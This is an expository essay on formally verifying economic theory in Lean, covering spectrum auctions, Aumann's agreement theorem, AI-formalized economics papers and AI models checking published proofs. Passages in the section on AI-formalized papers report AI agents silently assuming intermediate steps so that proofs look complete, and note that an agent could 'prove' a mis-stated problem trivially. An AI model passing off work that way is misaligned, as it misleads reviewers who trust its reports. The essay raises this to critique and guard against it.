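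The bidders seem to have been guessing. The Totalisator Agency Board, which runs betting in New Zealand, bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won one, for which it paid NZ$100,000. Sky Network Television paid NZ$401,000 for each of four others. The winners bid a total of about NZ$9.4 million for the seven licences and paid about NZ$2.3 million. Milgrom concludes that the allocation was probably inefficient, although nobody can be certain without knowing what the licences were worth to each bidder.

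A proof assistant might have helped here if someone had tried to prove that honest bidding is dominant across all seven auctions, because the proof would have failed at a case like the broadcaster's. A proof for the auction of a single licence would have succeeded but would not have covered the actual sale. The VCG auction solves the problem by letting a broadcaster offer 400 for any one licence and no more for two. However, it requires each bidder to consider 127 combinations of the seven licences, and it is open to the collusion described above.

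The government responded by making winners pay their own bids. Milgrom points out that this hid the winners' profits from the public but did not guarantee higher prices, and bidders still had to guess which licences to bid on. According to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*, the country held its first auction with open rounds of bidding in 1996. The auction offered all the licences at once, so bidders could watch the prices and change their plans.

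Some economists judge the early sales less harshly. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that prices in New Zealand's cellular auctions were very similar to those in later American auctions of a different design, after adjusting for demographic differences. If so, the consultants' projection may have been further off than the prices. A gap between the winner's bid and the price also looks worse in a second-price auction because the public can see it, whereas in an ascending auction nobody learns how much higher the winner would have bid.

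### Which failures verification prevents

Defenders of verification can reply by pointing to sources of trouble other than bidders. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2015), in *Sound auction specification and implementation*, warn that large auctions can fail at great cost because the design lacks an intended property or the software does not follow the design. A big spectrum sale usually happens once, so a mistake can end in court before anyone can correct it. Designers test their rules with simulated bids, laboratory experiments and rehearsals, but these cover only the cases tried. A proof that no licence goes to two firms covers every possible set of bids, including ties and odd combinations that nobody thought to test.

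This is a good argument for verifying the software, but a weaker one for verifying the theory. Caminati and colleagues know of no famous errors in the theorems of auction theory, and they report that leading theorists do not doubt its important theorems. The theorists worry more that the theorems cover too little of what happens in a real auction. Kerber and colleagues describe an error in matching theory, a neighbouring field that studies how to assign doctors to hospitals or children to schools. In 2013, other economists found that many results in a highly regarded 2005 paper fail without an assumption that the paper had not stated. They found the gap without a proof assistant, but Kerber and colleagues think that formalization would probably have exposed it too.

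ForMaRE also proved a new theorem about whether an auction can return its revenue to the bidders. In *Budget Imbalance Criteria for Auctions*, Caminati, Kerber and Rowat (2014) consider auctions that charge or pay each bidder an extra amount that depends only on the others' bids, so that honest bidding remains best. They show that in a Vickrey auction, no way of setting these amounts makes all payments add up to zero for every set of bids.

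The two-bidder case is simple enough to check by hand. Let *f* be the refund to the first bidder, which depends on the second bid, and *g* the refund to the second bidder, which depends on the first. The refunds must add up to the price, which is the lower bid. The prices for the bids (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 1, and the prices for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to 0. But the total refund for each pair of bids is *f*(0) + *f*(1) + *g*(0) + *g*(1), so it cannot match both. The general theorem assumes the same refund rule for every bidder. Caminati and colleagues say they understood its exact conditions only while formalizing the proof, which helps authors more than reviewers.

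Caminati and colleagues expect their methods to have only a "second order effect" on auction design in practice. They write that the best-known failures come from the surroundings of an auction, as when competitors can threaten each other or openly look for ways to collude. In one of their examples, the seller uses the price of a first licence as the minimum for a second. A firm can then bid so much for the first that only a monopolist could afford the second. This rule gives a unique outcome with positive prices, so a proof of those properties would still succeed. Lange and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who blamed bad design when some European sales of mobile-phone spectrum in 2000 raised €20 per inhabitant while others raised €600. Whether verification could have saved any of that money depends on the mistake, since a design that attracts too few bidders can satisfy every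 formal property on ForMaRE's list.

Later projects have moved closer to software that people might use, and libraries built by AI systems now include auction theory. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias began their work while trying to write a VCG auction for a blockchain, where a program handles the money without a human auctioneer. They verified the general auction and a more efficient version for selling advertising space on web pages. They proved that the efficient version gives the same results as the general rule in that setting, so the theorem about honest bidding applies to it without a separate proof. They hope that bidders will one day check the proof with a program of their choice. Such a check would assure bidders that they lose nothing by bidding honestly, but it would not reassure the seller, who loses money if the bidders collude.

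## Aumann's agreement theorem: counting the assumptions

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. In his phrase, the two cannot "agree to disagree". Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 2026 the economist Scott Kominers and the company Axiom Math formalized the theorem in Lean, which was reported in a headline as AI finding a broken proof. The theorem is true and its proof takes half a page, but several of its premises are easy to miss, even in Lean.

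### A die and two observers

A person's prior is the probability they give an event before they receive any private information, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight of Alice and Bob, who each want to know the probability that the number is even. Alice learns only which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the number. Bob learns only whether it is low, {1, 2, 3}, or high, {4, 5, 6}. Economists call such a division of the possible states an information partition, and its parts cells. Alice's posterior probability is always ½, while Bob's is ⅓ if the number is low and ⅔ if it is high.

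Suppose the number is 1. Alice's posterior is always ½, so Bob knows it. Alice knows that the number is 1 or 2, so she knows that Bob's posterior is ⅓. Each knows the other's posterior, and they still disagree. This does not contradict the theorem, because Bob's posterior is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out 3. If the number were 3, Alice would know only that it was 3 or 4, and could not tell whether Bob's posterior was ⅓ or ⅔.

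Now Bob says "one third" aloud, so everyone learns that the number is low. Alice still says ½. Bob can then rule out 3, because if the number were 3, his announcement would have made Alice certain that it was odd. His posterior rises to ½, and they agree.

### The proof

Let μ be the shared prior and *E* the event. Let *C* be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and is both a union of Alice's cells and a union of Bob's. Before anyone speaks, *C* contains every face of the die, because Alice's cell {3, 4} overlaps both of Bob's. After both announcements, *C* is {1, 2}.

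Whatever is common knowledge holds everywhere in *C*. Alice cannot rule out any state in her own cell, in each of those states Bob cannot rule out any state in his, and this chain eventually reaches all of *C*. So if it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is *r*, then it is *r* in every one of her cells in *C*. For each such cell *A*,

μ(*E* ∩ *A*) = *r* μ(*A*)

Adding these equations over all her cells in *C* gives μ(*E* ∩ *C*) = *r* μ(*C*). If Bob's posterior is *s*, the same sum over his cells gives μ(*E* ∩ *C*) = *s* μ(*C*). Since μ(*C*) is not zero, *r* = *s*.

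### The "broken" proof

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Kominers and a group from Axiom Math announced the Lean version at an anniversary workshop in Paris. Their paper, *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally: Aumann's Theorem and Assumption Accounting in Lean*, is the first public result of EconLib, Axiom's project to formalize economic theory.

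Axiom's AI system, AxiomProver, starts from a problem in ordinary language. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate program checks. The code repository, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, contains the system's inputs and outputs for Aumann's theorem and for a "*p*-belief" version, which requires people only to give a fact a probability of at least *p*, rather than to know it. The repository also contains a final version of Aumann's theorem, cleaned up by hand.

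Fortune's headline, *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), is stronger than the article, which says that Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated "but never actually proved". When Kominers asked colleagues about it, they replied, "Oh, well, that makes sense. Aumann knows this." A machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI finds 50-year-old flaw in widely used economic theorem*, then attributed the flaw to the theorem rather than the proof.

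The repository's description does not identify the unproved step. It may be the equivalence of the two definitions of common knowledge, one as an endless list of who knows what and the other using the set *C*. Edward Green (2012) notes in *Events Concerning Knowledge* that Aumann only sketched the argument for this. If this was the gap, a short induction along the chain described above fills it, and nobody had doubted the result. The case would then be more like Vickrey's theorem, whose formal proof also needed steps that economists leave out, than like the Higgs theorem, which was false.

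Fortune also quotes Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, on a saying among Lean users that a proof is wrong if it cannot be formalized. This is too strong, because the quantum physicists who formalized Stein's lemma at first left standard facts unproved in Lean that had long been proved on paper.

Aaronson asked readers what the formalization had taught anyone, given that economists have known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. One commenter, Michael Frank Martin, answered that a common prior is more than the theorem needs. If Alice's prior is μ₁ and Bob's is μ₂, it is enough that

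μ₁(*E* | *C*) = μ₂(*E* | *C*)

That is, they give *E* the same probability if all they know is that the true state is in *C*. The proof above confirms this, since with separate priors the two sums show that *r* = μ₁(*E* | *C*) and *s* = μ₂(*E* | *C*). But this means the weaker premise is just the conclusion, *r* = *s*, in other symbols. A premise is more useful if someone can judge it before knowing whether the two people agree. The common prior can be judged this way, because one can argue that people with the same information ought to have the same beliefs.

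Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, use an intermediate condition. They require Alice and Bob to have the same probabilities for all events, but only given the smallest piece of information both could have received in the true state. They found this condition by hand, and they cite attempts to weaken the common prior dating back to 1999. Aaronson's doubt therefore seems fair for the common prior. Assumption accounting, meaning recording which premises a proof uses and where, is more useful for premises that economists seldom mention.

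### Four assumptions missing from the usual wording

More than a decade before the Lean version, the philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, picked out four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses and the usual wording omits:

- The two people commonly know which prior they share.
- They commonly know that both update it by conditionalization, which means taking probabilities given what they have learned.
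- They commonly know that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.
- They commonly know that neither of them ever updates on something false.

The usual wording requires the two people to have the same prior, but not to know this about each other. Lederman's first counterexample relies on this difference. It is the die example above with only Bob's prior changed. If the number is low, Bob has the ordinary prior. If it is high, his prior gives 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9. Among the high numbers, the even ones then have 2/9 out of 6/9, so Bob's posterior is ⅓ there as well. Since his posterior is now ⅓ in every state and Alice's is ½ in every state, both posteriors are common knowledge, yet they differ.

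Yet if the number is 1, Alice and Bob have the same prior. They don't commonly know this, because Bob cannot rule out a 3, and if the number were 3, Alice could not rule out that Bob had the lopsided prior. A prior can depend on a die here because a state in such a model describes everything relevant, including what the people are like. Lederman adds that it is not enough for them to commonly know that they share some prior if they do not commonly know which one.

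The last assumption on the list can fail when someone trusts a stuck barometer. Suppose Alice and Bob both start by giving rain a probability of ½. Alice trusts a barometer that reads "rain", but Bob knows that it is stuck and would read "rain" in any weather. Alice is now certain of rain, Bob stays at ½, and each is right about what the other believes. If it does rain, Alice has updated on something true, but the two still agree to disagree, because she would have updated on the same thing in dry weather, when it would have been false.

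These counterexamples matter because people often use the theorem to draw conclusions from persistent disagreement. Scientists and jurors go on disagreeing after long and sincere discussion. If people with a common prior could not do that, these scientists and jurors would have to be irrational or have different priors. Lederman quotes the economist Stephen Morris, who called an argument of this kind perhaps the most compelling one against common priors. The counterexamples show that the argument fails, because the disagreement may come from a failure of any of the four assumptions. Aaronson's informal summary comes close to including these assumptions. When asked whether two people could use the theorem to settle a question such as who will win an election, he replied that they would have to share a prior, be perfectly honest and rational, and know all that, "and so on ad infinitum".

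### How premises disappear into definitions

Formalizing the theorem does not automatically bring Lederman's list to light. In outline, a Lean version might begin like this:

```lean
variable (prior : Ω → ℝ)
variable (cellA cellB : Ω → Set Ω)
```

Here `Ω` is the set of states, `prior` gives the probability of each state, and `cellA` and `cellB` give what Alice and Bob learn in each state. None of this looks like an assumption about what people know. But there is only one `prior`, so Alice and Bob share it, and it does not depend on the true state, so neither can be in doubt about it. To express Lederman's counterexample, the author would have to write

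```lean
variable (prior : Person → Ω → Ω → ℝ)
```

which allows a different prior for each person in each state. The kinetic-energy theorem also had a premise inside a definition, but a reader of the definition could see it there. Here the premise consists in something that a function does not depend on, so there is no line of code to read.

| Premise | Where it enters a formal version |
|---|---|
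| Alice and Bob share a prior and commonly know which | a single `prior` for both people and all states |
| They update by conditionalization | the definition of a posterior as μ(*E* ∩ cell)/μ(cell) |
| They update only on truths | every state lies in its own cell |
| They know what they know | a person's cells do not overlap |
| There are finitely many states | the declaration of `Ω` |

Lean would make some authors notice the conditions on cells. An author who leaves `cellA` and `cellB` as arbitrary functions will get stuck at the step that adds up the cells and have to add hypotheses about them. A ready-made definition of a partition already includes these conditions, so an author who starts from one assumes them without noticing.

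A definition can also assume more than the theorem needs. Requiring that cells not overlap assumes that people know what they do not know. A watchman who notices when a dog barks but concludes nothing from silence violates this assumption. The watchman's cell is {bark} after a bark and {bark, silence} after silence, and the two overlap. Lederman proves the theorem for people like this too, provided there are finitely many states. Lean's tools can flag a hypothesis that a proof never uses, but not a definition that is stronger than necessary.

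Lean's rule that division by zero gives zero can hide one more premise. Aumann assumed that the relevant cells have positive probability, since otherwise a posterior would be 0/0. Using the table's definition of a posterior, an author could prove the theorem in Lean without that assumption. If *C* has probability zero, so does every cell in it, and Alice's and Bob's posteriors agree only because Lean's rule sets both to 0.

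Yang and Brandenburger give an example of a disagreement that Lean's convention would hide. There are four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and both people are certain beforehand that the state is *d*. Alice's cells are {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*}, and Bob's are {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*}. If the state turns out to be *b*, both learn that they were wrong, and the shared prior does not determine what they should believe instead. Alice becomes certain of *b* and Bob of *c*. Each is also certain of the other's view, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, so they agree to disagree about *b*, with posteriors of 1 and 0. Under Lean's convention, both posteriors would be 0.

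### Infinitely many states

Aumann's model has at most countably many cells. Models in finance usually have a continuum of states, because a trader may receive, say, a normally distributed signal. Each exact value of the signal then has probability zero, so adding up the cells one by one doesn't work.

Green found a further problem, which involves non-measurable sets. These are sets of real numbers so irregular that the usual theory of probability cannot assign them a value. In Green's example, a manufacturer wonders whether a scientist will be able to prove in court that a product is harmful. The states run from 0 to 1, and the product is harmful below ½. For certain harmful states *x*, the scientist cannot distinguish *x* from the safe state *x* + ½. If these *x* form a non-measurable set, the probability that the scientist knows the product to be harmful is undefined, and the manufacturer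 cannot calculate an expected profit. This can happen even though each of the scientist's cells contains only one or two states. The set *C* in Aumann's proof can be non-measurable for the same reason, and then μ(*C*) does not exist.

A proof assistant would help here only if the author attempted the general case. Mathlib's theorems on adding probabilities require a proof that the sets are measurable, so an author who worked with a continuum would encounter the gap. An author who declares `Ω` finite would not, because every subset of a finite set can be made measurable. The resulting theorem is correct, but someone may later apply it to a model in which `Ω` is infinite, which it does not cover.

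Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used Aumann's result to prove that, under certain conditions, people with a common prior will not trade merely because they have different information. According to Green, Michael Brennan and Henry Cao applied this no-trade theorem in 1996 to traders with normally distributed signals, which its finite setting does not include. Green proved that Aumann's theorem holds for many continuous models if the information partitions are regular enough, as they are when each person's information is a measurable function of the state. Whether the no-trade theorem also extends to these models was still open in 2012. In many finance models, economists include "noise traders", who trade for reasons outside the model, because they believe the theorem would otherwise rule out speculation.

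Even when the model is measurable, people in practice rarely have exact common knowledge of exact probabilities. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) replaces both with approximations. If two people have approximate common knowledge that their posteriors lie in certain intervals, the posteriors can differ only by a limited amount, which depends on the widths of the intervals and the quality of the approximation.

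### Does antitrust law depend on this?

Fortune reports that EconLib's founders think it could reshape how American law uses economic theory. The article also says that the merger guidelines federal agencies use in antitrust cases are among the things built on Aumann's theorem, and that the foundations were never formally examined. The second claim is true only if "formally" means with a proof assistant, because Lederman, Green and many of the economists they cite had examined the foundations closely.

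The connection to mergers is also loose, because the arithmetic used to assess them is undisputed and doesn't involve common knowledge. The 2023 American guidelines rely partly on an index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. Suppose four firms have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20, and the two smallest want to merge. The index would rise from 2,600 to 3,400, so the presumption applies. But if the firms persuade a court that the market is twice as large, with many tiny rivals in the other half, their shares halve and the index after the merger is only about 850, so the presumption no longer applies.

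Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics, often uses Lean and has no ties to Axiom. In ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*, he says that a Lean library of economic theory would "absolutely" be useful because economists could build on each other's results. Several people would still need to approve new results, though Albrecht thinks Lean goes a long way towards removing that need. An expert witness whose testimony rests on a model could presumably also use such a library to show that the conclusion follows from the premises, so the other side would have to attack the premises.

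But Albrecht says that the big antitrust disputes are about how to define the market and which firms compete in it, and "aren't about proving results in a model". Albrecht does not think AI can formalize those questions yet. Albrecht points out that the argument in the appeal over Google's search business is about what the words of the earlier Microsoft decision mean.

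## Economics papers formalized by AI: who checks the translation

Aumann's theorem is a single result with a short proof, but AI systems can now formalize whole economics papers for researchers who do not know Lean. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents 20 papers as formalized. Nikhil Garg, who studies markets and algorithms at Cornell Tech, wrote none of the Lean code for them. Garg released the project in June 2026 and has since renamed it AppliedModelingLib. Lean has checked every proof in these papers, so the remaining question is whether the theorems it checked are the ones in the papers.

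### From a paper to a short file of claims

A researcher gives an AI agent a link to a paper. The agent lists the paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems, charts how they depend on each other, and translates them and their proofs into Lean. It puts the definitions and theorem statements, without the proofs, into a separate interface file. For a 2004 paper on fair division, this file has 303 lines out of 80,496. A reviewer compares the interface file with the paper, and Lean's kernel checks the rest. Under the instructions for AppliedModelingLib, a first human audit should not require the proof files.

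The dashboard is a web page that shows each Lean statement next to the original so that a reviewer can record whether they match. The project stores each verdict with a fingerprint of the Lean statement, and the verdict expires if the statement changes, a safeguard that Douglas's printed lists of axioms lack.

On 2 July 2026 the public repository held 20 complete papers, 4 partial ones and 986,391 lines of Lean. Garg was an author of 14 of the complete papers. The other six are well-known works such as David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on stable marriages. The partial papers needed mathematics that Lean's libraries lacked. In two of them, for example, the agent assumed results about how hard certain problems are for computers to solve.

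By early June, when 13 papers were complete and about five were in progress, the agents had used 22.8 billion tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure usage. At OpenAI's list prices this would have cost $16,416, or roughly $900 a paper, but Garg paid nothing because OpenAI donated the subscription.

The work also took a good deal of Garg's attention. The logs for this period contain more than 2,000 prompts. Many were only instructions to keep going, but in others Garg asked the agent whether a theorem stated the paper's claim or whether a supposedly finished result still depended on something unproved.

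### What turned up in the papers

Garg reports no fatal errors, but the agents found unstated assumptions, slips that were easy to repair, and incorrect proofs of true theorems. They found new proofs of those theorems.

One unstated assumption was in a 2025 paper on product ratings that Garg wrote with Thomas Ma and others. A new product with one bad rating would look terrible, so the platform adds some imaginary ratings, *ηα* good ones and *ηβ* bad ones. If a share *q* of buyers like the product and *t* of them have rated it, its average score is

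(*ηα* + *tq*)/(*ηα* + *ηβ* + *t*)

The score also depends on which buyers happen to leave a rating. Its variance is

*tq*(1 − *q*)/(*ηα* + *ηβ* + *t*)²

The paper states that a larger *η*, meaning more imaginary ratings, strictly reduces the variance. With *α* = *β* = 1, *t* = 10 and *q* = 0.8, raising *η* from 0 to 5 reduces it from 0.016 to 0.004. But if everyone likes the product, all its real ratings are good and the variance is zero whatever *η* is. The Lean theorem therefore requires *q* to be strictly between 0 and 1.

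The other slips were of similar size. A bound in a paper on recommendations lacked a factor of 2, which didn't affect the main result. The fair-division paper has a proof that cuts an interval into pieces, each worth at most some amount to every person. The written instruction is to make each piece as short as possible, but it should be as long as possible, because the shortest such piece has zero length and the procedure would never get past the starting point.

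Garg does not know what authors should do about such findings. If every gap of this kind needed a published correction, the field would be "drowning in errata".

### How a translation goes wrong

Most of the project's errors were in the translations, not in the papers. In early attempts, a term could change meaning from one statement to the next, although each statement looked right by itself. The agents sometimes assumed an intermediate step instead of proving it, as in the AI translations of physics problems described earlier. A search for `sorry` misses this gap because the proof of the resulting weaker theorem is complete.

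Garg's main defence is back-translation. One AI model, without access to the paper, translates a Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical language. A second model, given no other context, checks whether the result is equivalent to the paper's wording. Suppose the paper's claim is that the variance decreases, but the Lean statement has ≤ instead of <. The back-translation would then be that the variance does not increase, and the second model could detect the difference. A further audit examines how the statements fit together.

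The judge found 24 matches and 3 mismatches among 27 statements in the ratings paper, and the project's report explains the mismatches as conditional results. But all the judges are the same kind of agent as the one that wrote the Lean code, and Garg warns that they may make the same mistakes.

The names in the code are another weakness. The first model is not given the paper, but the code contains names such as `squared_bias_convex_in_quality`. The model could write "the squared bias is convex" from the name alone, without checking how the code defines "convex". It might well translate the vacuous `NearlyIdeal` premise from the first section as "the measured value is nearly ideal". Replacing the names with meaningless labels would make the test stricter, much as Douglas keeps physical vocabulary out of axioms.

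By July, the dashboard showed human verdicts on only 10 of the 865 statements for review in the 24 papers. All 10 were from the ratings paper, and two were marked "uncertain". Reviewing the remaining 855 at ten minutes each would take more than 140 hours, and the reviewer would have to know both Lean and economics. Garg calls this step the key bottleneck and expects most users to rely on the AI judge. Garg thinks that may be good enough for conference submissions, but not where the stakes are high.

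### Convexity

One of the two uncertain verdicts concerns a theorem about the ratings model. Subtracting the true quality *q* from the average score gives the bias, which for *α* = *β* = 1, *η* = 5 and *t* = 10 is (1 − 2*q*)/4. Its square is zero at *q* = ½ and largest at 0 and 1, so the platform misjudges very good and very bad products the most. The theorem is that the squared bias is a convex function of *q*. With shorter names, it reads:

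```lean
theorem squared_bias_convex (h : η * α + η * β + t ≠ 0) :
  JensenConvex (fun q => squaredBias α β η t q)
```

This looks like the claim in the paper, provided that `JensenConvex` means convex. A function *f* is convex if, for all *x* and *y* and every λ from 0 to 1,

*f*((1 − λ)*x* + λ*y*) ≤ (1 − λ)*f*(*x*) + λ*f*(*y*)

In other words, the graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Mathematicians often use "Jensen convex" for a weaker condition that requires this only for λ = ½. The two conditions are equivalent for continuous functions, such as the squared bias, but not for all functions. If a careless definition covered only λ = 0 and λ = 1, every function would satisfy it and the theorem would be trivial.

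Lean would catch some wrong definitions. If the inequality were reversed, for instance, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. The danger is a definition that is too weak when the term appears in a theorem's conclusion, or too strong when it appears in a hypothesis, since a hypothesis that is too strong makes the theorem cover fewer cases than its readers think.

The definition of `JensenConvex` is in the shared library, so a reviewer who reads only the interface file cannot check it. Ideally, one person would check the definition for everybody. A short proof that it agrees with Mathlib's definition of convexity, which people have reviewed and used for years, would be even better.

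### Thompson sampling

Garg's second example is a whole definition. A platform that uses Thompson sampling to choose which product to show draws a possible quality for each product at random, according to its current beliefs, and shows the product with the highest draw. Suppose it is sure that product A has quality 0.6, and believes that B has quality 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise. It then shows B 30% of the time, although B's expected quality is only 0.41. This gives a product that might be very good a chance to prove itself. In Lean, again with shorter names:

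```lean
def ThompsonSampling (belief : PMF (V → ℝ)) (policy : PMF V) : Prop :=
  ∃ best : (V → ℝ) → V,
    (∀ q v, q v ≤ q (best q)) ∧
    policy = belief.bind (fun q => PMF.pure (best q))
```

`V` is the set of products, `belief` gives the probability of each list of qualities, and `policy` gives the probability of showing each product. The third line requires a rule, `best`, that picks a product with the highest quality from any list. The last line requires `policy` to match the probabilities produced by drawing a list at random from `belief` and applying the rule. Garg writes that someone unfamiliar with Lean cannot easily tell whether this is Thompson sampling, "including the author of this paper".

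The definition passes Douglas's test for vacuous premises. The object said to exist is the rule, which nobody could tailor to an arbitrary policy because the beliefs determine the policy except when products tie.

The definition does seem to leave out an important case, however. `PMF` is Mathlib's type for distributions that attach probabilities to individual points, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The usual belief about a product with good and bad ratings is a beta distribution, a smooth curve over all qualities from 0 to 1, and the imaginary ratings in the model above correspond to such a curve. A beta distribution gives each exact quality, such as 0.7, a probability of zero, so it is not a `PMF`. A fine grid of qualities would approximate it closely, and the omission may be harmless, but the project's validation report lists the definition as checked without mentioning the omission.

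A grid also allows ties, which almost never occur with a smooth curve. If two products are both certain to have quality 0.5, the rule `best` must pick the same one every time. A platform that tosses a coin between them would not be using Thompson sampling under this definition, though most people would say it was.

### Definitions written by experts

A second, independent project with the same name takes the opposite approach to definitions. In *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an expert specifies each concept and checks that the Lean version captures it, while AI tools help with the code and the proofs. The library is much smaller, with a little over 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems, but it includes classic results such as Arrow's theorem on voting and Roger Myerson's optimal auction. It adds no axioms to Lean's own.

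Bei and colleagues found AI very effective at filling in short proofs and repairing them after a definition changed. It was less reliable at choosing definitions, where it sometimes produced statements about the wrong object or ones that later work could not reuse. To address this, they keep the basic definitions small and introduce assumptions only in the theorems that need them. For example, their definition of a game consists only of strategies and payoffs. A theorem that an equilibrium exists can then state the premise that the number of strategies is finite, so a reader will see it there.

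Even careful definitions contain premises. The library's type for preferences requires that a person can compare any two options. So someone who cannot rank a candidate they have never heard of has no preferences in this sense. Economists commonly make this assumption, so few will object, but it will not appear among the hypotheses of a theorem about voting.

The library also states open problems, with `sorry` in place of the missing proof, so that people and AI systems can try to solve them. A wrong definition would be especially harmful here. One problem is whether indivisible goods can always be shared out so that nobody envies another person's bundle once any single item is removed from it. The statement has to require that every good goes to someone. Otherwise leaving everyone with nothing would count as a solution, and an AI system could prove the statement in a line or two without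 solving the intended problem.

Garg sees the two projects as opposite ends of a trade-off between speed and human care, and tells the agents to use definitions from human-curated libraries where they exist. This looks like the easiest way to reduce checking, since an expert needs to approve the definition of "convex" only once, while each paper's new theorems need their own check.

### Looking for errors without a proof assistant

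Researchers can also ask an AI system whether a proof is right without using Lean. Toda (2026) did this in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* with four published papers whose errors Toda had helped to identify or correct. The cleanest test was Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, because the correction had appeared only that month. In one step of the proof, Tirole concluded that the interest rate must settle at a particular level because a certain quantity shrinks to zero, but the rate could instead grow without limit while capital shrinks to zero.

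None of the systems found this gap unaided. Gemini and Claude at first called the proof correct, and a commercial checking service, Refine, raised only minor points. ChatGPT Pro noticed some smaller gaps but endorsed the result. Once Toda pointed to the faulty step, ChatGPT Pro agreed and eventually constructed a different counterexample from the published one, with a complete proof.

ChatGPT Pro did better on a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. The proof assumed that if a sequence never settles to a limit, it must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. Asked only to check the proposition, it gave a counterexample to that assumption, sin(log(*t* + 1)), which swings between −1 and 1 forever but ever more slowly. By *t* = 1,000, no single step changes the value by more than about 0.001. ChatGPT Pro then proved the proposition correctly and, in Toda's opinion, more elegantly than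 the published correction. It also found gaps in a 2019 paper by John Stachurski and Toda on its first attempt.

Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That fits the Tirole case, but for the other two proofs the model was told only which proposition to check. The corrections to both had been public for years, though, so they may have been in its training data. The experiment covered only four papers and used the models of May 2026, so it shows little about how often such a search would succeed today.

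As Garg points out, a search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a proof is right, whereas a Lean proof establishes the formal statement. An attempt to formalize Tirole's argument would have got stuck at the faulty step, unless the agent assumed that step.

Toda's fourth case shows where a conversation with an AI system can help and Lean cannot. Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang split a stock's price into two parts and called one of them a bubble. The standard definition of a bubble is the amount by which a price exceeds the present value of future dividends. Toda and Tomohiro Hirano have argued that the model contains no bubble in that sense, and Miao and Wang have published a reply. Lean would accept a proof that the part they called a bubble is positive, regardless of whether the name is right. When Toda asked Claude and ChatGPT Pro whether the model had bubbles in the standard sense,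 both answered no.

Without these tools, often nobody checks a proof. By Toda's count, ten referees and advisers at four journals assessed the 2019 paper, and none seems to have read the proof. Toda therefore expects a competent person with a good AI model to do better than a typical referee.

### Choosing premises to get a conclusion

Toda and a co-author repaired Tirole's proposition by adding assumptions, and Stachurski and Toda repaired their own the same way. Garg's agents also added an assumption, requiring *q* to be strictly between 0 and 1. Mathematicians do this routinely. But a theorist can also start from a conclusion and adjust the assumptions until it follows, which the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer calls "theoretical cherry picking". The Lean code would look the same either way, since it doesn't record the assumptions the author tried and dropped. AI makes cherry picking easier,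 because an agent can try many sets of premises overnight.

*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) examines how such models are later used. A chameleon is a model whose conclusions people apply to the real economy despite its dubious assumptions. A passage from the essay, quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014), describes how this happens. An economist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Others shorten this to "Q shows that X" and begin to treat X as plausible. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, they reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X should stand until data refute it.

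In a simple example from bank regulation, a bank has assets of 100, which it can fund with deposits or with shareholders' money. Depositors accept low interest, so each unit of deposits saves the bank 0.01 a year. If nothing else matters, the bank should fund itself entirely with deposits. But suppose the assets lose 8 in value one year in ten, and a bank with less than 8 of shareholders' money then fails, at a cost of 30. Failure then costs 3 a year on average, while deposits never save more than 1, so the bank should use 92 of deposits and 8 of shareholders' money.

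Lean would certify both conclusions. An author could state the first as a theorem with the hypothesis that assets never lose value, and any reader would see the problem. But if the author left losses out of the model altogether, the theorem would have no hypothesis about them, just as a formal version of Aumann's theorem with a single prior has no hypothesis that the agents share it.

Pfleiderer is not neutral on this subject. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2012), including Pfleiderer, argued in a letter to the Federal Reserve that the best response to worries about banks' solvency is to reduce excessive leverage and risk. That does not weaken the point about chameleons, which applies equally to models that favour stricter rules.

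Some economists think modelling is itself the remedy. Deirdre McCloskey has charged that models can "show" whatever their authors want. In an interview published by Stanford CIS, an economist replied that models keep arguments coherent and reveal the assumptions their conclusions depend on. Dani Rodrik goes further and claims that models come with explicit user's guides. Veit (2021) considers this too optimistic.

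Formalization gives Rodrik's claim some support. In Lean, nobody can shorten "X follows from these assumptions" to "X", because anyone who uses the theorem has to prove its assumptions or repeat them. But policy advisers write in English, where they can leave the assumptions out, and "a verified theorem shows that X" sounds even more impressive than "Q shows that X".

The fundamental theorem of asset pricing links the absence of riskless profits in a market to the existence of a certain way of reweighting probabilities. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) proves it for a market with finitely many states and for two kinds of one-period market, and says that it does not cover the general theorem for many periods. A summary that "the fundamental theorem of finance has been verified" would omit this limit. It might also suggest that real markets offer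 no riskless profits, which the theorem does not imply.

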